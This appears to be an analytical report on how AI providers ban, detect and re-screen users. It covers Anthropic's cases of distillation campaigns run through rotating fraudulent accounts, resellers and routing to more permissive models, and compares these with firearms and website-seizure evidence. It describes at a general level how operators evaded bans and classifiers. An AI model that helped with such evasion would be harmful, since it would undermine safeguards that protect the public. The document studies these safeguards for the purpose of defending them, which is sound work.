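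In June 2025, OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account because of the user's messages about violence. Eight months later, in February 2026, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found that the attacker had returned with a second account. It is unclear whether the second account played any part in the attack. The ban did leave the new account unconnected to the user's earlier messages, so the staff who had read those messages had no reason to look at it.

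OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it would get better at detecting banned users who return. It also loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police, and said that under the new criteria it would have reported the first account. The looser criteria probably matter more than better detection, because closing an account doesn't stop a dangerous person from acting without it.

### A biology platform that came back within days

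Anthropic describes a much faster return. In May 2026 its safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the research, which aimed to make the chikungunya virus, a cause of severe pain and fever, spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not sell. Anthropic banned every associated account and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic.

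The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and the platform's users were still reaching Claude through other companies' services. The chikungunya project continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

The bans therefore achieved little. The classifier was more effective. It had blocked every exchange connected with the original request, and after the bans the developer rewrote the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. In another case, a researcher in an unsupported country who was studying bird flu got help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked the work. Anthropic judged that help to be mostly clerical. A classifier works the same way for every user, so a false identity does not defeat it.

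A reseller also hides its customers from any records check. Anthropic found that one account, which looked like a single user, was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Closing the account cut them all off, but Anthropic could not have checked them against a sanctions list because it had only the reseller's randomly generated email address.

A banned user who switches to a competitor may still get answers from the same model. Over ten days, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. A person banned from Claude who switched to Kimi at that time could have kept receiving Claude's answers without knowing it.

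### Counting the fraudulent accounts

The largest campaigns aimed to copy Claude through distillation. Anthropic's September report attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. The accounts changed over the three months, so dividing the total by 3,500 would not give a meaningful number of exchanges per account.

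Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June of extracting Claude's responses. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a 10 June letter in which Anthropic reported almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that Anthropic told White House officials the same.

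The June and September totals overlap, so adding them would count many exchanges twice. The September count includes 36 of the 45 days covered by the letter. If the letter's 28.8 million exchanges were spread evenly over the 45 days, about 23 million are in both totals. That leaves 128 million in the September total for the 56 days after 5 June, or 2.3 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later found exchanges that it had missed.

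The table compares the cases for which Anthropic has given accounts, exchanges and dates together.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, June 2026 | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 | about 26 |
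| Xiaomi, March and April 2026 | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 | about 6 |

A usage limit would stop an account that sends a request every 100 seconds. Accounts that each send six or even 26 requests a day look like ordinary customers, so a provider has to find what the accounts have in common, such as a payment method or the timing of their requests.

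The averages also conceal how quickly accounts came and went. Suppose that about 3,500 Alibaba accounts were active at any time during the 45 days in the June letter. If 25,000 accounts passed through in total, each lasted about six days:

3,500 × 45 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 6.3 days

The operators would have opened more than 500 accounts a day to replace those they lost, though this is only a rough estimate because the 3,500 figure comes from the peak.

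Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a similarly resilient network from earlier in the year, which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. In the Alibaba case, Anthropic banned a whole pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against those accounts together.

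Bans still make such a campaign more expensive, especially when they come quickly. If each replacement account cost $10, the 25,000 accounts in the June letter would have cost Alibaba $250,000, or less than a cent per exchange. If Anthropic had caught each account after a tenth as many exchanges, the same campaign would have needed 250,000 accounts, costing $2.5 million. A large company could afford that, but it would also have to find ten times as many plausible identities and payment cards.

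Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to the next best sources, the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose protections they thought weaker.

### The revenue from customers in breach

Anthropic was paid for much of this use. It estimates in its prospectus that rule-breaking customers brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, counting sales made before it limited or ended their access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026). Total revenue was $33.242 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026). Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) puts this share at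 $1.66–2.33 billion, which is roughly $185–260 million a month.

The estimate covers every kind of breach of the usage policies or commercial terms, so a records check would have caught only some of the breaches. The customers probably include AI companies that trained models on Claude's responses, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Those companies were ineligible because of where they are based, but accounts in false names would have passed any check against a list of companies.

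The revenue shows that detection was late, but not how late. If all customers spend at the same rate, a thousand caught after one month bring in as much as a hundred caught after ten months. Anthropic expanded its detection in August and September, so some of the customers it caught then may have been paying since January. The estimate also leaves out customers Anthropic had not yet found, and the prospectus warns that some users return through replacement accounts and start generating revenue again.

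A provider earns more from ineligible customers the longer its exposure window. If Anthropic had caught these customers in half the time, and they had spent steadily and not returned, it would have earned about half as much from them. In the third quarter, the company made an operating loss of $567 million. If 5% to 7% of that quarter's revenue also came from customers in breach, they paid it between $850 million and $1.2 billion. Cutting them off earlier would have cost Anthropic less than that, because it could have saved or resold the computing power they used, but it still had a financial reason not to hurry.

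Anthropic tightened enforcement anyway, and warned investors that this could slow its growth. Timofei Voronin, a researcher at Moscow State University, suggested to Vedomosti that it gave up the "grey" revenue because investors might have reacted badly to a company that broke its own rules. The timing is consistent with this, since Anthropic expanded its detection shortly before it filed the prospectus. If Voronin is right, having to publish the figure helped push Anthropic to enforce its rules, as a regulator might have. Anthropic says the gap between serving a customer and catching a breach is common across the industry, but its competitors do not appear to publish a comparable number.

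### What users in Russia turned to

Ivan Kopylov's estimate that nine in ten active Russian accounts had met a restriction is a guess, and his company, MWS AI, stands to gain if Claude looks unreliable because it sells AI services to Russian businesses. The estimate also counts a request for documents the same as a permanent block, and does not include how many people opened another account afterwards.

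Russia accounts for little of the money Anthropic's rule-breaking customers were paying it. Vedomosti puts the Russian grey market for foreign AI models bought through Chinese intermediaries at 100–150 million roubles a month, a few million dollars at most. That is roughly 1% of what those customers were paying Anthropic each month, and it includes spending on other companies' models.

Some Russian businesses have moved to models that Anthropic cannot switch off. iXBT's *Claude массово блокирует россиян* cites figures from the Russian firm ArchiTech AI, whose requests to Chinese models rose from 15.4% of the total in May to 38% in November. More than half of the MWS AI customers surveyed planned to increase their use of open Chinese models within three months because they feared a sudden cut-off. These figures do not show how much of the shift the bans caused. The ArchiTech AI figures start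 months before users reported mass closures in October, and Chinese models were improving throughout.

Chinese companies were already switching to Chinese models when Anthropic barred their foreign subsidiaries in 2025. Nicholas Cook, the lawyer who called the ban the first of its kind, expected its immediate commercial effect to be modest, partly for that reason, according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*.

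Unpredictable restrictions can also drive away customers who are still eligible. The US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which criticises the government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, argues that such an ad hoc approach gives customers more reason to adopt Chinese models with public weights. A provider can reduce this risk by publishing its rules and giving notice of changes.

### What removing access has achieved in other fields

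No AI company appears to have published a study of what its removed users did next, so the measured effects come from elsewhere.

The firearms evidence is the most developed. In 1991 California stopped people convicted of violent misdemeanours from buying handguns. Garen Wintemute and colleagues compared people refused under the new rule with people who had similar records and had bought a gun shortly before it took effect. The buyers were about 29% more likely to be arrested later for a gun crime or violent crime. Some of those refused could presumably have found a gun illegally, but the refusal still seems to have made a difference. A later statewide study by Alvaro Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues found no clear change in gun deaths over the ten years after California adopted the rule and wider background checks, though a rule can affect the people it covers without changing a statewide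 total.

Carolina Díez and colleagues compared American states from 1991 to 2015. The rate of homicide by intimate partners was 9.7% lower where the law both barred people under domestic violence restraining orders from having guns and required them to hand over any they already owned. States that pass such laws may differ in other ways, so the laws may not have caused the whole difference.

These results apply only partly to AI. A provider can end access in seconds, whereas California has yet to disarm thousands of people on its list of armed and prohibited persons. But the effect of revoking AI access probably fades sooner, because a banned chatbot user can lawfully subscribe to a competitor the same afternoon, while a barred gun owner needs a seller who will break the law.

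Police action against websites that sell cyberattacks is a closer comparison, because their owners can also reopen quickly online. In December 2022 American authorities and their partners seized dozens of these sites. Anh Vu and colleagues found that more than half returned, after a median of one day. But the returning sites drew 80–90% fewer visitors because customers had to find them again, and the number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%. The fall lasted at most six weeks, and a second round of seizures had little effect. A reseller of AI access that loses its accounts may likewise lose customers even if it is running again within days, but the provider would have to keep withdrawing access, with less effect each time.

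Bank account closures are much weaker evidence of what revocation achieves. British banks closed more than 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, compared with about 45,000 five years earlier, according to their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. These figures don't measure how much crime the closures prevented, and a fraudster who loses one account may open another elsewhere.

### Whether re-screening is worth its cost

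Re-screening is easiest to justify in trusted-access programmes. People who join them to do a job often leave it. If 15% of members changed jobs each year and nobody checked, about 39% of a programme's original members would have left the job that justified their approval within three years:

1 − 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.39

Most of them would be harmless, but the programme would no longer be restricted to the people it had vetted.

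Checking members is cheap. The figures from security clearances suggest that a programme with 10,000 members would need about one employee to handle its alerts. If that employee cost $150,000 a year, the work would cost $15 per member per year. The checks would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of a $15 million loss by one percentage point, and a serious cyberattack can cost far more than $15 million.

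Removed members also find it harder to return, because a new email address is not enough. They have to pass the vetting again and may need an employer to vouch for them. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that classifiers cannot reliably tell a drug researcher from a weapon maker in highly technical work, and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Those programmes depend on the provider knowing who its users are now, so the case for them also supports re-screening.

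Revocation also has lasting effects on organisations that work openly. Alibaba and ByteDance show that large companies will evade a ban, but a company that relies on false or personal accounts cannot sign a contract, sell a product openly built on the model or count on keeping its access.

The opposing case is strongest for ordinary accounts. Records checks find people who give their real names, and people who intend to break the rules have the most reason not to. In the earlier example, the check by name and date of birth correctly matched 190 barred people and wrongly matched 100 innocent customers. Suppose 150 of the barred people return after three days under another identity or through a reseller, and the other 40 stay away for the rest of the month. The innocent customers keep their own names and wait 14 days for their appeals.

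Days without access, barred users = 150 × 3 + 40 × 30 = 1,650

Days without access, innocent users = 100 × 14 = 1,400

If no barred users had returned, they would have lost 5,700 days, about four times as many as the innocent users. With returns, the two groups lose almost the same number. Returns therefore reduce the benefit to less than a third, while the cost of the reviews and the harm to innocent users stay the same.

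Other checks can also affect harmless users. After the February distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters used most. Genuine students and founders now have to provide more evidence, while fraudsters can try another route. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Cutting off these projects enforces the regional rule, but for most of them it prevents no obvious harm.

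Both arguments are sound because they concern different accounts. Providers should re-screen vetted members often and require employers to report when those members leave. For ordinary accounts, they should run the sanctions checks that the law effectively requires and spend the rest of the money on classifiers and on finding networks of linked accounts. Asking millions of subscribers for passports would add little, because determined users would borrow or buy someone else's.

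The case for re-screening vetted members also depends on how far the restricted models stay ahead of public ones. If public models trail by six months, a member removed in December can get the same capabilities from a public model by June. Revocation keeps that person about six months behind for as long as the gap lasts. The delay helps when defenders can use it to fix the flaws that the newer model finds, but it helps much less against someone who is prepared to wait.
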